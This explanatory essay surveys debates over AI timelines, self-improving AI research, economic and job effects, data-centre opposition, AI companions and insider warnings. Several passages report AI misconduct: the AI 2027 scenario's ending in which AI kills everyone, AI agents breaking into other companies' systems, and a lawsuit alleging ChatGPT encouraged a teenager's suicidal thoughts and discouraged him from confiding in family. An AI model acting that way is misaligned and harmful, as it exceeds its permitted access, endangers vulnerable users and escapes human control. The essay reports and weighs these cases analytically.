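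*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) turned similar premises into a story. Daniel Kokotajlo had also worked at OpenAI, Eli Lifland has a strong forecasting record, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their material to be more readable. The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses each AI model to help build the next. In one ending the company keeps racing and AI eventually kills everyone, while in a more hopeful one the company slows down. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*.

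The scenario measures the feedback with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain improves its methods as much in one week as it would have in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, reaches 3 by January 2027, and then climbs steeply. But even a very high multiplier doesn't allow endless progress. If human researchers would run out of possible improvements after ten more years, AI working 100 times as fast would run out after 36.5 days.

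### The changing dates

The year in the title was the one the authors thought most likely, not the one by which they gave AGI an even chance. These can differ a lot. Someone might think 2027 likelier than any other single year but still put most of the probability on the many years after it. The authors' even-chance dates were always later than 2027 by the time they published, and they have moved in both directions:

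| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The most recent of these forecasts define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. Around the start of 2026, several newspapers reported that AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, had postponed its predicted date for the end of the world. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* complained that the reports compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the median date in the new one. The complaint was fair, though Kokotajlo's date had still slipped by more than two years in nine months.

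AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecast back toward earlier dates because coding agents had improved faster than the group expected. In another update that summer, the group estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. The scenario had been wrong about China, where the government does not seem to have merged the country's AI projects, and even more wrong about how much the public would worry.

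This is a respectable record, even though the forecasters graded themselves. But for 2025 and 2026 they had mostly extended existing trends. In their scenario, AI's contribution to its own development becomes dominant only in 2027, and they warned that their uncertainty grew substantially from that point. So although their success so far is good evidence for the trends, it is weak evidence for the intelligence explosion they describe.

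### The slow view

Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, published their alternative in the same month as *AI 2027*. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they also call normal. Their argument also has three premises:

1. Inventing a technology, building useful products with it and adopting those products are separate steps.
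2. People and institutions can change only so fast, which limits adoption.
3. Better AI does little to remove that limit.

They conclude that the transformation will take decades. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan illustrates this with programming. Large language models are the invention and an AI code editor is the product. Adoption begins when individuals use the editor to make simple apps, and much later people may reorganise their lives around software made for one person. Electricity took a similar course. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little until they redesigned the whole factory around electric power, and that took almost forty years.

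The essay *AI as Normal Technology* is mainly about what happens after a model is released, so the quality of a new model neither confirms nor refutes it. Many readers took it as a prediction that AI would stop improving, and when GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025, some decided that the slow view was right. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) told these readers that they might have misunderstood the essay.

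*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but says it does not follow that the technology is normal. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* makes a more specific objection. After twenty years of development, Waymo's self-driving cars could not yet take passengers on freeways or in snow, because each improvement needed careful trials on real roads. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, became better at chess than any human after only a few hours of playing against itself. AI research may be more like chess than driving, in which case the slow steps of adoption would not hold it back.

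The word "normal" has critics on the other side too. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk to educators, Watters (2026) treats it as a rhetorical move. The word is more reassuring than the argument behind it, since a technology as normal as electricity could still upend most people's work.

By 2026 the slow view had become more conditional. In the conference speech *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds unless there is a break with the past, for instance because AI begins to improve itself. Even then, he said, nothing a company achieved in its laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. This position leaves the first two premises of the fast view open, so the main disagreement is over the third.

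### Can AI do AI research?

Good evidence for a fast transformation would be an AI system that invents a better way to train AI without having seen the answer. The usual tests require less. RE-Bench, created by METR, consists of seven open-ended machine learning problems, such as adapting the old model GPT-2 to a new purpose. A score of 0 means no improvement on the supplied code, and a score of 1 matches the work of human experts. Epoch AI reports that the best AI score rose from 0.61 at the end of 2024 to 1.13 a year later.

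That result supports the fast view, although the later score covers only five of the seven problems. Epoch AI also points out that the problems are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike real research on millions of lines of code. A high score therefore doesn't show that AI can take over the job.

Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* describes a task closer to real research, in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested ideas about an open problem in AI safety. In five to seven days the models improved performance by 97 percent, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers. Anthropic was testing its own products, and two people are a small comparison group.

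The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 are more impressive still. Besides the Riemann hypothesis, AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best solution to many hard problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof uses a completely new construction. It's no longer plausible that AI can only recombine what people already know.

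But AI systems have an unusual advantage in mathematics, because a computer can check a formal proof with certainty and with little computation. A new training method may look good in a small experiment and fail in a large one that costs millions of dollars. An AI researcher therefore needs to judge which experiments are worth running, a skill the proofs mostly did not require. In early results from P-Zero Research, cited by the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's model Opus 5 matched human experts at such judgement, but only on tasks whose answers can be verified.

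Forecasters have tended to underestimate progress in the engineering part of AI research. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late 2025 survey about a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI score to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed, though that meant solving only five of the fifteen problems.

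In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reluctantly concluded in *Automating AI Research*, an issue of his newsletter Import AI, that AI would take over the whole research process. He did not expect this in 2026, but thought an AI model might train its own successor from start to finish within a year or two, probably starting with a small model. Experts at a workshop the previous summer had been divided. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that some observers saw full automation coming, while others saw AI as one more software tool. The 2026 evidence makes it hard to argue that AI is just another tool in coding, but it doesn't yet establish that research as a whole will be fully automated.

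### Would that make AI improve faster?

Even if AI could do most of a researcher's work, the remainder might limit how much faster research goes. If AI did 70 percent of the work instantly and people did the other 30 percent at their usual speed, the whole job would take 30 percent as long, a speed-up of a little over three times. A tenfold speed-up would require automating 90 percent. Aschenbrenner recognised this problem but thought it would cause a delay of only a couple of years.

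Aschenbrenner considered computing power the bigger obstacle. His friend James Bradbury had pointed out that tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, yet contribute little to progress at the leading companies. One explanation is that they lack the computing power for experiments, and a million AIs doing research on one company's computers might also have too little. Aschenbrenner replied that the AIs would make fewer mistakes, choose better experiments and learn more from small ones.

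Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has argued both sides. Its paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that companies could soon run so many AI systems as researchers that progress would become much faster without new chips. But *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), also from Forethought, calls limited computing power one of the strongest objections to this idea.

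Reliable measurements of how much AI already helps would settle part of the argument, but existing estimates vary widely. The AI Futures Project reports that a METR study found programmers worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI. METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic staff surveyed in April 2026 gave an average estimate of 4 times. They probably overestimated, because people are bad at guessing how long a task would have taken without help, and the respondents work for the company that sells the tool.

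Kokotajlo settled on a present speed-up of 2. He assumed that the gain from AI, meaning the speed-up minus one, doubles every five months, and that companies will have fully automated coding when the speed-up reaches 20. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. With METR's figure of 1.04 it would take 44 months, and with a figure of 4 only 13. Uncertainty about the present speed-up therefore moves the forecast by about two and a half years, even if the gain keeps doubling every five months.

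METR's November assessment of research inside Anthropic gives the second premise some real support. But a company can work two or three times faster for a while without causing an intelligence explosion, and nobody has yet seen whether the speed-up leads to further speed-ups.

### Does ability turn into power?

If the slow view is right, impressive models should have only modest effects on the economy for years. Kapoor and Narayanan write in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that before a new ability affects the economy, somebody has to build a product around the model, customers have to reorganise their work, and regulators may have to agree. Narayanan points out in his slides that tests of a model don't show whether anyone will find the product useful.

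In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research and concluded that AI's effect on the overall economy has so far been hard to separate from ordinary fluctuations.

Estimates of how much AI will add to annual productivity growth differ widely. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects about 0.07 percentage points, a gain that would be very hard to notice. His estimate is low because he thinks most of the tasks AI could take over are of low value or can't yet be automated reliably. The economists Aghion and Bunel estimate 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points, depending partly on how widely companies adopt AI.

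On the fast view, the economy changes after AI becomes superhuman, so a weak effect so far doesn't refute it. Even *AI 2027* describes life in late 2026 as fairly ordinary, with a booming stock market and a bad year for junior programmers. The weak effect does show that very impressive AI can exist without changing the economy much. Stronger evidence against the fast view would be a system that outdid people at nearly everything and still had little effect on productivity for several years.

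Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about how advanced AI would affect economic growth. Without any assumption about AI progress, the median respondent in every group expected annual US growth of about 2.5 percent. If AI surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, experts expected growth of about 4 percent. By contrast, in one economic model that the paper discusses, productivity grows by more than 18 percent a year after AGI.

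The researchers also found that most of the disagreement among experts came from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less of it from different views of how fast AI would improve. So even if everyone accepted Aschenbrenner's first two premises, most of the disagreement about long-run growth would remain.

Revenue is the best evidence that adoption is faster than the slow view implies. Epoch AI calculates that the leading AI companies' revenue grew almost fivefold in 2025. The AI Futures Project reports that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. Customers don't usually increase spending that quickly on something they can't use, but they may be paying for trials or for code that never becomes a product.

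AI's power to do harm doesn't depend on adoption in the way its effect on jobs does. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, published in May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson accepted the slow view of jobs but rejected its view of risk, and asked whether AI was a normal technology at all. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that they had never relied on slow adoption to limit misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change its habits. They rely instead on resilience, such as better defences against hacking. Their point applies equally to the break-ins that summer, when AI agents entered other companies' systems without anyone needing to adopt anything first.

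The third premise therefore needs to be split into a claim about damage and a claim about growth. AI's abilities can already cause damage quickly, but they have been slow to produce growth. A superintelligence might remove the obstacles to growth. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call that expectation "technological determinism" and say that many heads of AI companies share it. They may be right that it underrates institutions, but calling it determinism doesn't show that it is false.

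### Is faster better?

How fast AI will change the world is a separate question from how fast it should. Kokotajlo expects rapid change and wants to prevent it. Aschenbrenner also expected it, but wanted his own country to win the race. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change and would like people to adopt the useful parts of AI sooner.

The most famous argument for speed is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published in October 2023. He credits technology with nearly all material progress and says that AI could save lives in medicine, on the roads and elsewhere. He concludes that anyone who slows AI down causes deaths it would have prevented, which he calls "a form of murder". He also claims that a campaign against technology has run for decades under names that include existential risk, tech ethics and risk management. His firm invests heavily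 in technology companies, including AI companies.

Andreessen also praised effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that began online in 2022. In December 2023 *Forbes* identified its best-known founder, who posted as "Beff Jezos", as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. Verdon argued from thermodynamics that the universe favours forms of life that capture and use more energy, and that people should help this process by building more intelligence. But even if physics does favour such growth, that is no reason to want it.

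Andreessen's argument about lives is much better, and one can put rough numbers on it. About 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrived. Delaying it by a year would then lead to 60 million preventable deaths, or 0.75 percent of everyone alive. But if that year reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, the delay would save more lives than it lost. If superintelligence prevented only a tenth of deaths, a reduction of more than 0.075 points would be enough.

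Andreessen can't dismiss existential risk as propaganda and then count the lives lost to delaying AI, because the count depends on the size of that risk. His opponents have to show that people would use the extra time to make AI safer, since otherwise the delay would only lead to avoidable deaths.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, defended part of the manifesto in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He agreed that the benefits of most technology far outweigh its harms but thought superintelligent AI might be an exception. He proposed speeding up technologies that mainly help defenders, such as vaccines and secure software. This is more useful than advice to speed up or slow down everything, though many technologies, including AI that finds security flaws, help both attackers and defenders.

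According to Axios, a July 2026 essay from the *AI 2027* group proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making laboratories more open and spreading power among more companies and countries. The LessWrong reply to Narayanan and Kapoor makes the usual objection to delay, that a country will be less safe if it slows its defences while its adversaries improve their attacks.

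### Hype and bubbles

People who doubt the fast view often say that AI is "all hype" or "a bubble", as if these meant the same thing. *Hype* is a claim that a product does more than it can. A *bubble* is a market in which investors pay more for companies or data centres than their future profits will justify.

A Google demonstration in May 2026 is a good example of hype. The company said that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan, with three colleagues, pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long. Students often write simple operating systems, so the agents could have copied one, and others could not check because Google released neither the code nor the prompt. Yet the critics also thought the experiment added to the evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck. The exaggeration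 also doesn't show whether Google's shares are overpriced, since the company makes most of its money from advertising.

A bubble can also form around a technology that works. British investors lost fortunes on railways in the 1840s, even though the railways were useful. AI companies could similarly lose money if several of them sell equally good models and competition forces prices down, because customers would then get most of the benefit.

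An AI company's technical results and its revenue can diverge widely, as OpenAI's did in autumn 2026. In October and November it released proofs that mathematicians had sought for decades. Yet Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026) put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, hardly changed in two months. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly, and two flat months don't prove that investors have overpaid. Even if a crash followed, the proofs could still be correct.

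In late 2025, some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel attributed high valuations and the rush to build data centres to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring companies much more revenue without many more staff. A crash could slow AI progress, because companies that could no longer borrow would buy fewer chips and run fewer experiments. The AI Futures Project's dates don't account for this, since the group now bases them on the assumption that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible.

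## Jobs, data centres and AI companions

Most people have more immediate concerns about AI than when an intelligence explosion might happen. They may fear for their jobs, live near the site of a new data centre, or wonder what a chatbot is telling their teenager. The debate about jobs was well under way by 2017, but worries about data centres and chatbots became widespread only after the release of ChatGPT.

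### Occupations and tasks

The best-known estimate of how many jobs machines could take comes from *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), which put about 47 percent of US employment at high risk within the next ten or twenty years. Frey and Osborne worked with other researchers to judge by hand whether computers could completely take over each of 70 occupations. They then trained a program on those judgements and used it to estimate the odds of this for 702 occupations.

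*The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage, 2016) gave a much lower figure than Frey and Osborne. It estimated that machines could take over an average of 9 percent of jobs in 21 mostly rich countries, from 6 percent in South Korea to 12 percent in Austria. The figures differ because Frey and Osborne treated everyone in an occupation alike, while Arntz and her colleagues looked at the tasks that individual workers do.

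Suppose a country has 1,000 bookkeepers, and software can do everything in the standard description of the job. A count of jobs at risk by occupation would include all 1,000. But if 800 of the bookkeepers also spend much of the day chasing late payers and explaining the figures to their managers, a count by task would include only the other 200.

The task-based method is more realistic, but it can understate the risk to jobs. If software does a fifth of each bookkeeper's work in an office of five, nobody's job is automatable, but the employer may decide that four bookkeepers are enough. The higher estimate has a worse problem. *Behind the headline number* points out that it depends on a subjective choice of which occupations count as fully automatable. Both figures also describe what machines could do, not what employers will pay to automate.

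### From drivers to office workers

The two teams agreed about which workers were most exposed to automation. Frey and Osborne found that the risk fell steeply as wages and education rose. The World Economic Forum's *A robot is coming for your job?* (2016), a summary of the OECD research, reports that less-educated workers faced considerably more automation. In a set of slides, Osborne predicted that high-skilled jobs would be relatively resistant, and classed 87 percent of creative jobs in Britain as low risk and none as high risk. Musk's 2017 warning to the governors that transport jobs would be among the first to go was therefore quite conventional.

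Generative AI upset this ranking. By the end of 2022 anyone could ask a program for a picture, an essay or computer code, while people still drove most lorries. In May 2025 Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise US unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. His company sells software that does office work, so he had an interest in making it sound powerful, although businesses rarely advertise by predicting mass unemployment.

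One plausible reason beginners might suffer first is that much of what a new graduate knows comes from textbooks and written procedures, which language models have also learned from. An experienced colleague knows things that nobody wrote down, such as which client always pays late. Employers have also traditionally given beginners routine work that is easy to check.

### The Stanford payroll study

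The most discussed evidence on early-career workers comes from three Stanford economists. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which first appeared in August 2025, reported a 13 percent relative fall in employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) updated it a year later with data up to June 2026.

The economists used payroll records from ADP, a company that handles wages for other firms. The records cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time American workers a month. The economists sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a large language model could do. Jobs such as software development and customer service counted as highly exposed. They then compared employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

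Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. So for every 100 young people in each kind of job at the start, there were 89 and 110 at the end, and 89 is 19 percent less than 110. By the same measure the gap was 15 percent in July 2025. (The original 13 percent was lower because it adjusted for changes at each firm.)

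Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The fall is also concentrated in occupations where people tend to have AI do whole tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it as a helper. This difference is the strongest sign that AI is involved, because there is no obvious reason a general slump in office work would produce it.

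Iscenko and Millet (2026) consider the AI explanation flawed, and the Stanford data do show exposed and less exposed occupations diverging before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. Critics have also pointed to the rise in interest rates. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, the Stanford economists' reply, argues that rates affect employment in general but do not explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more. The gap has also kept widening long after rates peaked.

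The update tests several explanations by comparing occupations that are alike in other ways:

| Adjusted for | Employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed, ages 22–25 |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Working from home | −15 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points |

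Adjusting for interest rates makes no difference here, but adjusting for education halves the gap, and the last two figures are no longer statistically significant at the usual threshold. Employers may have wanted fewer graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. They may also have wanted fewer because of AI, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the economists were looking for. These data don't show which explanation is right. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues also warn that the gap is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys, and they don't claim to have shown that AI caused it.

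### No general effect so far

The same study found no sign of job losses across the economy. Total employment at the firms rose by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed occupations. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a large fall in their employment barely changes the total.

Other researchers reached similar conclusions using different methods. Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale and Brookings reported in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations was changing only a little faster than it had when computers and the internet spread. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in occupations exposed to AI to official records, and found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours in the first two years after ChatGPT's release. Both studies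 predate the more capable AI agents of 2026.

The US lost 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, yet unemployment fell to a low 4.0 percent. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) attributes the fall to people leaving the workforce, which shrank by a million in a year. Official statistics count people as unemployed only if they are looking for work, so they leave out a graduate who gives up and goes back to university, or someone who retires. One economist Rainey quotes called the report "awesomely strong" because most people who wanted work had it.

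The unemployment rate therefore doesn't show well how beginners are doing, though it does give good reason to doubt that mass unemployment has arrived. It doesn't refute Amodei's five-year forecast, which runs until 2030.

### Why companies say they are cutting jobs

Goldman Sachs, an investment bank, has counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that the count includes only layoffs that companies announced and attributed to AI. It leaves out jobs that disappear because nobody replaces the people who leave, and jobs that companies decide not to advertise.

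A company's stated reason for layoffs is weak evidence of their cause. A firm that hired too many people or is losing customers would rather tell investors that it is becoming more efficient. A firm that has replaced staff with software may prefer to talk about restructuring, to avoid bad publicity. Some companies also cut jobs to pay for AI, not because AI is doing the work. Andy Challenger, whose firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks layoffs, said in April that even where AI was not replacing the jobs, it was taking "the money for those roles".

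His firm's monthly figures show how unreliable the label is. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 announced job cuts in May 2026, a record and about 40 percent of that month's total, but for only 1,265 in October. AI did not become less capable over the summer, so something else caused the drop. A few very large announcements may explain part of it, and companies may also have changed the reasons they gave for cuts.

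Goldman's economists have tried to estimate the effect without relying on what companies say. As of June, their model put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries that AI affects, or less than a tenth of a percent of the American workforce in a year. They find the losses in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. Osborne's slides had suggested that graphic designers were at low risk. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes an August analysis in which the bank called the effects "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers".

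People who lose their jobs may suffer for some time. In October Goldman reported that displaced workers aged 35 and over were faring worst, and that finding a new job was taking about five weeks longer, according to Lichtenberg's *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*. This is consistent with the Stanford result, because young people may find it hard to get a first job in an occupation exposed to AI while older people find it hard to replace a job they have lost.

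AI has also created jobs, many of them in construction. Goldman estimates that since 2022, construction employment connected with data centres has grown by 319,000 jobs more than the general trend. Most of those jobs end when the buildings are finished.

### Data centres as a local issue

A data centre is a building full of computers. The largest ones used for AI need as much electricity as a city, and many also need water to cool the machines. People who live nearby complain about the electricity and water use, the land that data centres occupy, and the noise of fans and generators. Supporters point to investment, jobs and property taxes, but their case is harder to make because the AI benefits users everywhere, while only people nearby have to live with the noise.

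A data centre can affect the power bills of people who live too far away to hear it. If a utility has to build new lines and power stations for a data centre, it may spread the cost over all its customers, including people who have never used a chatbot. But where the grid has spare capacity, a large new customer can lower household bills by taking on some of the fixed costs. The effect on bills therefore depends on the grid and the contract. Claims about water vary just as much and can be badly wrong, as Hao's was about the planned site in Chile.

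Many residents have made up their minds without waiting for better figures. Jamil Davis, who organises voters in northern Florida, said that when his group knocked on doors and asked people about their problems, "utility bills, data centers" came up almost every time. Mahoney (2026) quotes him in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* and traces the opposition partly to Black residents of Memphis who had fought pollution from a data centre owned by Musk's AI company.

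On 3 November 2026 voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centres, and took the more restrictive side in 40. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, lists what the measures did:

| Result | Measures |
| --- | --- |
| Approved a full or partial ban | 17 |
| Approved a six-month halt | 3 |
| Approved zoning rules, a public vote on projects or financial guarantees | 5 |
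| Approved a non-binding statement of opposition | 2 |
| Rejected a non-binding statement of support | 7 |
| Rejected rezoning or another step that would have helped a project | 6 |
| Rejected a stricter review of projects (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 |

Only 20 of the measures imposed any kind of ban or halt on data centres, and nine had no legal force, although Mahoney writes that voters everywhere except Harwood banned data centres or halted all planned ones. Some of the bans are partial. Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that four towns in Ohio banned only data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 20,000 American homes. Grove City, also in Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that covers more than 50 acres, draws more than 20 megawatts or uses more than 500,000 gallons of water a day.

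The results are still striking, but they don't mean that 98 percent of American towns oppose data centres, because citizens' petitions produced more than half of the measures, and petitions succeed where opponents are already organised. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures. An October poll by Bowling Green State University, in which 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres, is a better guide to opinion there. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in the state after calling his opponent "the face of data centers", but Democrats did well across the country that day and he might have won anyway.

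Voters in Ohio can keep a data centre out of their town, but the company can usually build it somewhere else. Local bans will slow AI development only if so many places pass them that companies run short of sites with power.

### AI companions and the lawsuits

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for friendship, comfort or romance. Some companies design chatbots for this purpose, but people also use general ones such as ChatGPT this way. According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*, 27 percent of American adult internet users have significant emotional or social interactions with chatbots, and a third of those users consider the chatbot a friend.

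Lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers did most to turn AI companions into a public controversy. In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after becoming intensely attached to one of them. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI over his suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that he had got around its safeguards and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than a hundred times.

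Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots in late 2025. In January 2026 the company and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families.

A settlement doesn't establish who was at fault. The conversations are better evidence of what a chatbot will say to a child in despair than a survey is. A company can be to blame for what its chatbot says, whatever else was going on in the child's life. But the conversations are weaker evidence of how often chatbots cause such deaths, because some of a product's hundreds of millions of users will be suicidal for unrelated reasons, and lawyers bring the worst cases.

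The argument for AI companions is that many people have nobody else to talk to late at night. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that most American children say they use chatbots for homework and when they feel stressed, lonely or anxious. The researcher Franke Föyen, quoted in The Express Tribune's *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows*, said that even licensed professionals may struggle to tell a chatbot's advice from an expert's. But he warned that companies design general chatbots to keep people engaged, which may not be what a troubled person needs.

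Users have mixed feelings too. In the Elon University survey (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026), many of them said their chatbots gave them comfort, confidence and good advice. But more than a third said the chatbot agreed with them too much, and a majority expected AI to make people lonelier. In Britain, Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) found that only one in four young people trusted their AI companion completely or quite a bit.

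### What the Gallup study can show about loneliness

In the largest of these surveys, which appeared in November 2026, Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital questioned online more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that a third of the respondents had used AI as a companion and 68 percent had asked it for advice. About 93 percent had at least one strong friendship in person, so most of those who had used AI as a companion must also have had a human friend.

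Autonomy's figure for Britons aged 18 to 24 is far higher, at four in five, but it counts anyone who has interacted with an AI companion, including people who tried one out of curiosity and don't rely on it for company. Opinions of the companions also varied between countries. Almost half of the young Australians who had one rated the relationship highly, compared with 12 percent in Poland.

In a Gallup survey, young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup questioned each person only once, so nobody can tell from the answers whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first, as the researchers acknowledge. Chatbots may make people lonely, or lonely people may seek out chatbots, which might even help them. Something else, such as moving to a new town, may also leave a teenager both lonely and more inclined to talk to a machine.

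The researchers also found that lacking a trusted adult outside the family stood out as a characteristic of young people who had none of the kinds of friendship the survey covered, even after accounting for country, age, gender and relations with parents. This doesn't prove a cause either, but it suggests that chatbots are at most one part of the problem.

Researchers could find out whether AI companions cause loneliness by following teenagers for several years to see whether those who start using one become lonelier than similar teenagers who don't. An experiment that assigned some people to use a companion and others not to would be more convincing, but few parents would enrol a vulnerable child in it.

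### People with no view on superintelligence

Graphic designers, residents of Ohio and worried parents joined the debate about AI, though they had little reason to follow the quarrel between Yudkowsky and his critics. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible can still agree with any of them. Their complaints also have obvious remedies, such as help for people who lose their jobs, a say for residents over what gets built in their town, and limits on what chatbots may say to children.

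Local opponents of data centres are useful allies for people who want to slow AI down for other reasons, since someone who fears extinction and someone who fears a higher power bill can both vote against the same data centre. But the alliance could easily end, because a company could meet most of the objections in Grove City by paying for its own power station, recycling its water and silencing its fans, and still use the building to train a superintelligence.

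## Warnings from inside the AI companies

Since 2023, a number of people working on models at AI companies have called the work dangerous, often while resigning. The public has to decide how far to believe them, because nobody outside a company can judge a model it has not released.

An insider's warning can deserve more weight than an outsider's because insiders may know things that others don't, such as what the newest models can do or how a company behaves before a launch. They may also lose money or damage their careers by speaking out, and people seldom take that risk to say something they don't believe. But some insiders, such as those with shares in an AI company or a job waiting at a rival, may profit from a warning whether or not it is true.

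A researcher who gives up a fortune to warn of extinction is almost certainly sincere, but may still be wrong about the danger.

### Hinton leaves Google

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, a few weeks before he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. He left to speak freely about the risks, according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). Hinton told the *New York Times* that he used to think general AI was decades away but no longer did.

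Geoffrey Hinton had worked on neural networks, the method behind modern AI, for about half a century, so few people knew better how such systems learn. He said that Google had acted very responsibly, and his warning was an expert's opinion about the future, not a report of misconduct. At 75 he gave up little by leaving the company, though he was casting doubt on his own life's work. He also had nothing obvious to gain, so people could weigh his opinion without wondering about his motives.

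### OpenAI in 2024

A year later, two leaders of OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence resigned within hours of each other. Many people read the departure of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, as a warning, but he said he was confident that the company would build safe AGI. Jan Leike did criticize the company, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power.

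Leike knew this firsthand because he had run the team. He may also have had a stake in the matter, because later that month he joined Anthropic, a rival that advertises its concern for safety. Sutskever founded his own AI company in June.

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, refused to sign and was prepared to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. After the report, Altman said he was embarrassed, and OpenAI dropped the threat.

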